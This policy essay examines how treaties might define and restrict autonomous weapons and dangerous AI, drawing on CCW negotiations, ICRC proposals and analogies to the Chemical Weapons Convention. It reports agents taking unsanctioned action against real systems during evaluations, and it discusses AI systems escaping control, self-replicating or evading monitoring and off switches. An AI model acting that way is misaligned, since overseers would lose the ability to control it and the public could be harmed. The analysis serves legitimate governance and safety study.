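The definition doesn't mention AI. A missile can choose its own target with only a receiver and a list of radar frequencies, circling until it detects a radar on one of them and then diving at it. A drone might use a lot of AI to steer and to label objects on a screen, but it isn't an autonomous weapon if a person has to pick the target before it can fire. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) likewise notes that some autonomous weapons don't rely on AI and that many military drones aren't autonomous.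 Because the definition is based on what the weapon does, the drafters don't have to define AI, and a manufacturer can't escape the rules by replacing a neural network with ordinary code.

Under the draft, a system counts as autonomous even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. An officer who tells a weapon to destroy any tank within ten kilometers has set the parameters, but the weapon picks the tank. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said in September 2026 that the definition covers a weapon that chooses among a class of targets. It seems not to cover a weapon that can attack only a particular formation that soldiers have picked out themselves.

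He also put on record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. The group had considered and rejected wording based on purpose. The definition therefore covers a weapon with an optional approval step even if its makers expected operators to leave that step on.

Countries argued for a decade over the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States among those that insisted on keeping it. The December draft keeps the word but makes it nearly meaningless, because a system still falls under the definition if it is used only to destroy equipment or injure people.

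The definition settles only which weapons the rules cover, much as a compute threshold can pick out models that deserve a closer look. It would be too broad for a ban, and several delegations stressed that a weapon can meet it and still be legal. The group has followed what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which the Swiss delegate described as clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

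### What the Red Cross wanted and what the experts agreed

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict well enough, and to restrict all others.

The experts' drafts already prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires. That law obliges armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The drafts did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, so the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed such a ban in August. The proposed rule would prohibit developing or using an autonomous weapon that a person's presence triggers, or whose "target profile" (the description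 it searches for) represents a person.

The ICRC argues that an autonomous weapon would have to recognize when a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, since attacking either is illegal. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could do this safely. An army might reply that an artillery barrage doesn't spare the wounded either. But the ICRC also expects autonomous weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals, and that worry would remain even if the weapons were more accurate than artillery.

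The ICRC's other proposal would limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become legitimate targets only because of how people use them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning and ordinary passengers in the afternoon. A tank's status doesn't change in this way, so a weapon that searches for tanks is less likely to act on outdated information.

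The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 5 September 2026, after three years and 30 days of formal meetings. It is a non-binding set of "elements" for a possible agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text defines the weapons, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that can't comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on late changes that removed the references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The changes also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law, which leaves out the human rights rules that govern policing.

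In den Bosch had already removed a paragraph on manufacture on 3 September. Under that paragraph in the December draft, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. They could keep "the minimum quantity necessary" for training and for developing countermeasures, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a laboratory keep a small amount of sarin. In den Bosch explained that some delegations wouldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. A treaty built on the remaining elements might forbid armies to use an unlawful weapon without forbidding companies to build and sell it.

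### One loitering munition under both texts

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Suppose one has a camera and software trained to recognize targets. The table shows how the ICRC's proposal and the experts' elements would treat four versions of it.

| What the munition does | ICRC proposal | Elements of September 2026 |
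|---|---|---|
| Can't strike until an operator picks the target | Not an autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon |
| Attacks any tank it finds in a set area | Allowed, within limits | Allowed if the attack complies with humanitarian law |
| Attacks buses that may be carrying troops | Forbidden | Depends on the same legal test |
| Attacks anyone it takes for a soldier | Forbidden, even to develop | Depends on the same legal test |

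The ICRC's rules settle the last two cases in advance. Under the elements, a commander would have to judge each attack, and another state that disagreed with the judgment would have to argue about the facts of a particular battle.

The legality of even the tank-hunting version can depend on where it is used. As an invented example, suppose its software recognizes 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian trucks for tanks. In a valley with 20 tanks and 400 trucks, it would correctly match 19 tanks and wrongly match 4 trucks, so about one match in six would be a mistake. Near a city with 20 tanks and 4,000 trucks, it would wrongly match 40 trucks, and about two thirds of its matches would be mistakes. An officer who could defend using the munition in the valley could hardly defend using it near the city.

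The risk of a mistake also grows the longer the munition searches. If it checked the same truck ten times and its errors were independent, the chance of it mistaking the truck for a tank at least once would rise from 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. The December draft therefore called for states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. It also called for them to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning during the flight, since nobody could have tested what it would then do.

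Those limits are sensible, but outsiders could rarely check them. Wreckage may not reveal which area an officer had set or whether somebody approved the strike, and Anews reports that public information often doesn't establish how far a human was involved in a particular attack. Inspectors would need the weapon's software and records. Before the experts adopted their report, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. It also said it did not take "control" to mean constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use, though another government could accept the same wording and mean something much stricter.

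### The review conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A year earlier, the General Assembly had asked the Geneva experts to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations".

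Open opposition in these votes has been small, but it includes Russia, a major military power. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) records that 166 states voted for the Assembly's December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, 15 abstained, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the convention's review conference, Russia's delegate argued that humanitarian law already applies in full, that nobody had made a convincing case for more restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control them. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons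 talks in Geneva*.

Russia is right that existing law covers these weapons, and no delegation disputes it. But the law doesn't settle how much an officer must know about a target that a machine will choose an hour later. If each state decides that for itself, armies will apply the same law differently. The claim that these weapons can reduce harm is plausible for one that attacks tanks in open desert, but much less so for one that has to distinguish fighters from farmers.

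The review conference ended early on 21 November, and its members gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Under the previous mandate, the experts were to produce "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". They are now to produce the instrument itself. Its legal nature is still open, and in 2028 they are to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

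The subject of the mandate may matter more than the missing verb. According to Anews, the instrument is to address how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states implement it, alongside "other possible measures". The ICRC presents its proposed ban on targeting people as an addition to existing law. Governments that oppose the ban can therefore argue that it falls outside the main task, and its supporters will have to rely on the phrase "other possible measures".

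About 100 states supported binding rules at the conference, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Digi24's *ONU a convenit să elaboreze reguli pentru armele autonome letale*. Russia also held up the agenda and objected to observers, including the European Union. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that some countries have the power and others have the majority.

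The majority could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Supporters of a ban on antipersonnel mines went outside this convention in the 1990s and wrote their own treaty, which most countries have joined, but not the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on autonomous weapons made that way could be much stricter, and it might still put some pressure on the states that stayed out. But it wouldn't bind several of the countries most likely to build the weapons. The Geneva process includes those countries, and so far they have used it to weaken the text.

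### "Specifically designed": the blinding-laser protocol

The ban on blinding lasers that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent is a 1995 protocol to this convention. It covers weapons "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye, or an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. The protocol defines the injury as an incurable loss of sight to below 20/200 on an eye chart. It doesn't cover blindness caused incidentally when an army uses a laser for something else, such as disabling the optics on a tank.

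This wording suits lasers fairly well, because choosing a wavelength, power and aiming system to blind people at a distance leaves evidence in the hardware and test records. Armies could also give up blinding lasers and keep the lasers they use to measure distance and guide bombs.

A ban on weapons "specifically designed" to target people would be harder to apply to software. The camera, wings and warhead of a loitering munition may be the same whether it hunts tanks or people. The difference is in its list of targets, which an army could change with an update the night before an attack. An inspector who examined the munition before the update would have found it legal.

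A weapon's ability to recognize people doesn't show what its developer intended. A careful developer would want the software to recognize people, because a munition can't avoid civilians it can't detect. A program that calls off an attack when a person appears needs the same recognition as one that launches an attack, and the two could differ by a single line of code.

A ban based on the experts' phrase "is capable of" would solve the problem of hidden intentions, but it would cover nearly every munition that can recognize people, including those built to spare them. The ICRC's proposal covers weapons "designed or used" to target people. The word "used" covers the overnight update, though investigators may learn of the update only after somebody has died. Prohibiting design could still be worthwhile because the design process sometimes leaves evidence. A company would have trouble claiming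 that it had built a weapon to attack tanks if it had trained the software on thousands of images labeled as enemy infantry and then tested how often the munition hit infantry.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on a much narrower limit outside Geneva. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account. The limit covers one decision that very few people can make, so they didn't have to define AI, autonomy or a level of capability. They also gave up little by agreeing, since neither leader was likely to want a machine to make that decision for him.

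The limit does not cover most ways AI could influence a nuclear war. A computer could analyze the radar data, conclude that missiles are on their way and recommend a response, leaving a president ten minutes to agree or refuse. A human would still make the decision, but with little chance to question the analysis. AI could also guide conventional attacks on the other side's nuclear forces, which might provoke a nuclear launch.

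The 2024 statement is a political commitment with no legal force and no inspections. Biden left office two months later, and American law doesn't oblige his successors to honor it. Russia, which has about as many nuclear warheads as the United States, was not part of it. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 gives them a forum for negotiating a more detailed commitment, such as a promise that no launch system will act without separate orders from two people. Such a promise would be hard to check, because each side would have to let a rival examine the software that controls its nuclear weapons.

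## What could do for AI what toxicity does for chemical weapons

Unlike the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima, a broader ban would need a general definition of dangerous AI, but the systems it might have to cover have little in common.

### Six systems under six bans

Six invented examples show how much these systems differ:

- a private frontier model for general use, trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP;
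- a small model distilled from it with 5 × 10^23 FLOP;
- a protein-design model, trained with 10^23 FLOP on biological sequences;
- an open model that somebody fine-tuned for cyberattack with 10^21 FLOP;
- a modest model with 8 billion parameters, trained with 10^23 FLOP, whose owner spends 10^20 FLOP of inference on one problem, about six million times what a short answer takes;
- a drone that uses a small vision network to find and attack people.

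The table tests them against one text for each object of prohibition. For training compute, technique and superintelligence, it uses the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. For weights, it treats the American export control of January 2025 as if it were a ban. For capabilities, it uses the red lines scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. For uses, it combines Article 5 of the EU AI Act with the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

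| System | Training compute | Technique | Weights | Capability | Superintelligence | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Yes | Only if unlisted | Yes | Yes, once tested | Only by presumption | Only a listed use |
| Distilled model | No | Only if unlisted | No | If it kept the ability | No | Only a listed use |
| Protein-design model | No | Only if unlisted | No | If its help is substantial | No | No |
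| Cyberattack model | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Modest model, long inference | No | Only if unlisted | No | If the test runs as long | No | Only a listed use |
| Drone | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The compute ceiling bans only the frontier model, which used 300 times the permitted amount. Inspectors would still learn of the distilled, protein-design and modest models in advance, because training runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval. Fine-tuning the cyberattack model took only 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in less than a day without anyone having to report it.

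The control on weights does not cover the distilled model, because nobody copied the original's weights, or the cyberattack model, because the model it was derived from was already public. The rule on techniques applies only when a developer does something new, and all six systems could be built with familiar methods. None of the six is a superintelligence. The frontier model falls under the ban on superintelligence only because MIRI's draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its compute limits without permission is trying to build one.

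Rules written for general-purpose models tend not to cover the protein-design model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides making a biological weapon into steps, assigning some to general-purpose AI and others to specialized biological tools. A ban on general-purpose models alone would not cover the steps assigned to specialized tools. Even the special threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order applied only to those trained with more than 10^23 operations, so the protein-design model would have fallen narrowly outside it.

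A capability ban reaches five of the six systems, but for the modest model the result depends on how long the testers let it run. Suppose the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a serious flaw in a program each time it tries, and that each attempt takes 100,000 tokens. In a test with ten attempts, it would succeed about 0.1 percent of the time. With 10^20 FLOP, its owner could make 62,500 attempts. If they were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

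1 − (1 − 0.0001)^62,500 ≈ 99.8%

Sixteen H100s at half speed could do this in three and a half hours. Real attempts aren't independent, and a small model may never solve some problems however many attempts it makes. The method also works only where the owner can recognize a success automatically, as when a program crashes. Still, a tester who reports that a model "can't" do something has to say how much computation the model had.

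The drone falls outside the capability ban for a different reason. Many phones can recognize a person in a picture, and the danger comes from connecting that ordinary capability to a warhead.

### Four candidates for a common property

Several AI treaty proposals cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model, but they borrow its institutions, not its definition of what is banned. Miotti took principles from it for a treaty on computation. Scher and colleagues copied its challenge inspections. Al Ramiah and colleagues want something like the OPCW to monitor AI, and compare AI infrastructure to chemical precursors and factories, which have both peaceful and military uses. They add that chemical weapons themselves are not dual-use. Chlorine complicates that claim, because it is both a finished toxic chemical and a common industrial product. It is also a closer parallel to a general-purpose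 model than precursors are, because both chlorine and the model can be misused without further processing.

To serve the same purpose in an AI ban that toxicity serves in the ban on chemical weapons, a property would have to limit the ban to things that can do harm and be the source of that harm. It would also have to be detectable by testing and apply to systems nobody has built yet.

General capability is the most obvious candidate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that risks generally rise when a system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, the same three properties Aguirre would base a ban on. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. A self-driving car better than any human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but the risk of losing control of it would be negligible because it can only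 drive.

That reasoning works for loss of control but not for misuse, since the protein-design model and the drone are both narrow. Customers also pay for general capability, whereas a factory that uses a toxic solvent would usually be glad to use a harmless one that worked as well. A ban based on general capability would therefore mainly affect useful systems.

Measuring it is difficult too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of general intelligence. For a system π, the score is

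Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every task μ that a computer could simulate. V is how well the system does at the task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate K exactly for every task, so an inspector would have to approximate. Specialized skills also hardly affect the total, which is a more serious problem for a ban. A task that takes 100 bits to describe counts 2^90 times less than one that takes 10, and the task of designing a pathogen would take far more than 100 bits to describe.

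Comparing AI with people avoids that formula, but the human standard rises over time. *From AGI to ASI* points out that better technology, education and textbooks make humans more capable, so a model could stop being superhuman without any change in its weights. The paper also considers a test under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. Examiners could at least compare results with and without human help, but this test would trigger a ban far too late, because a system could be very dangerous even if people can still improve its performance.

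The capacity to cause mass harm is a much closer equivalent to toxicity. It is what governments fear, it applies to narrow systems as well as general ones, and it doesn't depend on how a system was built. A developer also couldn't remove it without removing the danger.

Capacity for harm is harder to test in an AI system than in a poison. Human bodies are broadly alike, so toxicologists can state the dose that kills. An AI system's capacity for harm depends on who has the system. A protein-design model, for example, might be a serious danger with a trained team and a laboratory but useless to somebody without them. Examiners would have to specify the user's skills, tools and inference budget, then guess from safe exercises what would happen in a real attack.

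A ban based on capacity to escape human control would leave out most forms of misuse, since a cyberattack model or a drone may obey its owner perfectly. It would also cover some systems that aren't very dangerous, because, as Barnett notes, an AI able to copy itself and survive on its own might spread widely yet be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

Lawmakers haven't agreed on what escape means either. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, suggests that laws might prohibit systems capable of unrestricted self-learning, self-replication or "independent goal-formation". A court could perhaps recognize self-replication, but it would struggle to decide when a goal was the system's own. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found four quite different official descriptions of the danger. Emirati ethics documents, for example, reject AI that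 autonomously hurts or deceives people, while the EU's code of practice sets out when developers should not proceed. Only four of the 136 provisions on evaluation in the study call for testing whether people can stop or override a system, three from New South Wales and one from India.

The remaining candidate is the capacity to build more dangerous AI, which resembles the Convention's rule on precursors. A model that only writes training code could be a step toward one that kills people, much as an ordinary chemical can be a step toward a nerve agent. But the Convention can define precursors only because it also defines toxic chemicals. A ban based on this capacity would likewise need a separate definition of danger, or it would apply to every coding assistant that helps an AI company.

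### Barnett's four-part definition

Barnett combines the capacity for harm with the capacity to build harmful systems. He calls an AI system "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any of four conditions:

1. It can cause catastrophic harm directly.
2. It can substantially help to develop a system that causes such harm.
3. Someone could modify it to cause the harm.
4. Someone could modify it to help develop such a system.

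The second condition covers models that automate AI research. Barnett thinks developers will be especially tempted to build these, because their danger is less obvious than that of a system that could do the damage itself. The third and fourth prevent a company from escaping the rule by teaching a model to refuse. They would also cover an open model that nobody had yet fine-tuned for cyberattack, if fine-tuning would enable it to carry out catastrophic attacks. The drone would probably fall outside all four conditions, because one drone can't cause a catastrophe on that scale.

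Barnett wrote this definition to explain which systems governments should prevent, and it would need more work before it could serve as law. It doesn't specify how many deaths or how much damage count as a catastrophe. It also sets no limit on modification, and with enough further training a developer could turn almost any large network into a dangerous one. Nor is it clear how indirectly a model can contribute to harm and still fall under the definition. Suppose model A can help build model B, B can help build C, and only C can kill people. B meets the second condition, but whether A does depends on how broadly "help to develop" is interpreted.

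Nobody can yet measure some of the abilities in the definition. Barnett concedes that researchers don't know how to tell whether a system could set off dangerous AI development on its own, and that benchmarks often miss important abilities. That makes it hard to set clear red lines. In practice, the four conditions explain the purpose of the compute threshold in MIRI's draft.

MIRI's draft defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating superintelligence, including early steps toward it. The articles on chips, training and research give the details, which the technical body can change. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly combines a broad definition with adjustable rules. But MIRI's definition covers only the danger of superintelligence, so it leaves out the protein-design model and the drone.

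### Whether purpose can separate lawful from unlawful AI

Neither Barnett's definition nor MIRI's depends on why someone has a system. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) comes closer to a general purpose criterion for AI. It proposes defining AI "weaponization" by intentions, capabilities and effects, regardless of the amount of computation. Part of the reason is fairness, as the paper argues that controls based on scarce hardware shut poorer countries out of AI governance.

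One of its elements is "intentional employment or objective immediate capability". A crop-monitoring model might qualify if it needs only marginal changes to find military targets, but it doesn't if it would need substantial retraining or a new architecture, even though somebody might eventually convert it. This sets the limit on modification that Barnett's conditions lack, although officials would still have to decide how much retraining is substantial.

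The Convention's test requires both toxicity and the lack of a permitted purpose. *The LLM Mirage* uses "or" instead, so immediate capability can satisfy this element even when the holder's intentions are peaceful. Its test is therefore stricter on capable systems and gives a vaccine laboratory less protection than the Convention gives a waterworks.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is structurally impossible, because the two are "identical technologies with different deployment contexts." It contrasts AI with uranium, which power stations use at low enrichment and weapons use at high enrichment.

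The conclusion doesn't follow just because the technologies are identical, since the Convention separates lawful from unlawful chlorine. A purpose test is useful when the technology alone can't determine what is lawful. The paper's point about verification is stronger. It describes chemical weapons work as observable because it needs facilities, and AI work as unobservable because it is software. Investigators in Syria could examine the fins on a chlorine cylinder, but a company can change what a model is for by editing a few lines of instructions, without leaving anything for an inspector to find.

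A rule like the Convention's rule on types and quantities, which the OPCW calls the "principle of consistency", could help a little. For AI, the quantity could be the computation a holder uses to run a model. A school that says it runs a tutoring program shouldn't need 10^24 FLOP a month. The type could be the model's abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes ways to limit these, such as leaving harmful material out of the training data or using "machine unlearning" to suppress an ability afterward. A rule could require a tutoring company to use such methods to limit skills that no pupil needs. This would be harder for a general assistant, which is meant to help with almost anything.

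A ban based on purpose fails more seriously when a system does something its developer never intended. A chlorine leak at a waterworks may kill people, but it doesn't make the chlorine a chemical weapon, and safety law is enough to deal with it. The amount of chlorine in the tank limits the damage, whereas an AI system that escapes might copy itself, find tools and keep causing harm.

Scher and colleagues explain why a developer's intentions are a poor guide to how a model will behave. Engineers don't write a model's behavior line by line. Training sets billions of numbers automatically, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal or predict with certainty what it will do in a new situation. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, in ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems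 or people. The people running those evaluations were trying to measure capabilities, which almost any purpose test would permit, so a ban on AI held for harmful purposes would not have covered any of the 19 cases.

A purpose test can deal with people who misuse a system they control, but a treaty needs a separate condition about control for systems that might act against everyone's wishes.

### A sample clause

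The clause below is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any treaty or proposal. It follows the Convention's pattern of a general definition, permitted purposes and lists that officials can update.

> (1) A "dangerous AI system" is one that can, with tools and computation its holder could obtain, (a) kill more than 1,000 people in a single event or substantially help someone to do so, or (b) do most of the work of building a system that meets (a). A system also qualifies if someone could give it either ability with less than 10^22 FLOP of further training. (2) No state shall develop, hold, transfer or use a dangerous AI system, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so, except for a permitted purpose. The system's abilities, and the computation its holder uses to run it, must be consistent with that purpose. (3) The permitted purposes are science, medicine, industry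 and other peaceful work, and protection against dangerous AI systems. (4) A permitted purpose is a defense only while the holder can show that people can monitor, correct and stop the system. (5) An annex lists the amounts of training computation, and the results on capability tests, at which a developer must declare a system and admit inspectors. A technical body may change the annex by a two-thirds vote. The annex does not limit clause 1.

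Paragraph 1 adapts Barnett's conditions and includes a ceiling on modification. Paragraph 3 omits the Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption for law enforcement, which caused the worst dispute over the Convention's meaning, but police forces would surely ask to have it restored. Paragraph 4 has no counterpart in the Convention.

Suppose a university uses the protein-design model to develop vaccines. If the annex listed biological models trained with 10^23 FLOP or more, the university would have to declare the model. Examiners would then have to find out whether it gives substantial help to someone trying to kill on a large scale. They could run an uplift study with specialists. Governments have little practice at this. Schwab and colleagues found only two provisions that call for such tests, one in the EU's code of practice and one in the British institute's description of its methods.

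If the model qualified, the university could keep it. Vaccine research is a permitted purpose, and inspectors could check the proteins the model designed against the laboratory's projects, much as they might check a factory's chlorine against its sales. The model does nothing until a researcher gives it a task, so paragraph 4 would be easy to satisfy. A group that used the same model to design toxins for an attack would break the clause even before making any of them.

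Paragraph 2 would probably forbid the university from publishing the model. A chlorine supplier sells each cylinder to a known customer, but anyone could use a published model for any purpose, and the university couldn't show that all those purposes were permitted. A ban on publication would seriously hinder biology, where researchers depend on sharing their tools. An exception for open science would avoid this but remove most of the clause's protection.

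Suppose the company with the frontier model sells it as a general assistant. Examiners would probably find that the model met paragraph 1, as Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 suggests. The company's purpose is peaceful, and requiring the model's abilities to fit that purpose would hardly restrict it, because a general assistant can use nearly any ability. If the drafters demanded narrower purposes, they would in effect ban general-purpose models.

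The case would therefore depend on paragraph 4. A company can show that it has monitoring and an off switch, but it can't yet prove that the model will never evade them. If inspectors demanded proof, the clause would prohibit frontier models until researchers learned how to control them reliably, which is close to what the *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for. If inspectors accepted reasonable precautions, the clause would in effect be a safety regulation.

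Nobody can apply paragraph 1 to a model that doesn't exist yet, so before training the inspectors would have only the annex's compute figures. Unlike the Convention's schedules, the annex would therefore largely determine whether a new frontier model could be trained, and its figures would need frequent cuts as training methods improved. Putting the figures in an annex makes those cuts easier to adopt, but the technical body would still have to work out how large they should be.

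### The case for several separate agreements

Perhaps AI doesn't need an equivalent of toxicity. No single dangerous property of electricity links electric chairs, faulty wiring and power cuts, and governments deal with each separately. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, takes a similar view of military AI, judging an absolute ban likely infeasible because the technology is so widely available and has countless civilian uses.

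The Carnegie Endowment (2024), another think tank, expects AI governance to need several institutions, some including every state and others only a few. In most cases, governments would adapt existing bodies. Scher and colleagues put everything in one draft text, but they too expect different agreements to cover different parts of it in practice. They cite nuclear weapons, where states set up the inspection agency in 1956, brought the Non-Proliferation Treaty into force in 1970 and agreed to the START cuts in 1991.

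Separate agreements also make sense because different kinds of ban need different enforcement. Schwab and colleagues point out that a ban on a capability requires evaluation in advance, a ban on a use requires policing what people do, and a ban on an outcome requires incident reports and liability. People who test frontier models for dangerous abilities would have little to contribute to a military inquiry into a drone strike. Separate agreements would also let progress on one subject continue without waiting for another. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, records growing support for the two-tier approach to autonomous weapons, and those talks don't need to settle the definition of superintelligence.

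This argument is persuasive for drones but less so for a frontier model, which might fall under separate treaties on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Three bodies would then examine the same weights, perhaps with different thresholds, and a state could join only the treaty it liked. No treaty would cover a danger that nobody had foreseen, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention covers new poisons automatically.

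*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) proposes a compromise in which states would sign a broad framework convention with specific obligations on the issues where they already agree. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its protocols work somewhat like this. States could then address new dangers under the framework without first finding a property that unites those dangers.

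Separate agreements could also share inspectors. Barnett argues that governments need much the same infrastructure to slow, steer or halt AI development, because all three depend on knowing where the chips are and how they are being used. Nuclear agreements similarly share a focus on uranium and plutonium. Shared monitoring of chips would help enforce limits on the frontier model and other large training runs. It would help much less with limits on the drone or on fine-tuning an open model with a few chips.

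The main doubt about a framework is where it would start. If governments began where their national rules already overlap, they would probably address manipulation and surveillance first. Protocols on engineered pathogens and loss of control would come later, after harder negotiations, while developers continued to train more capable models.
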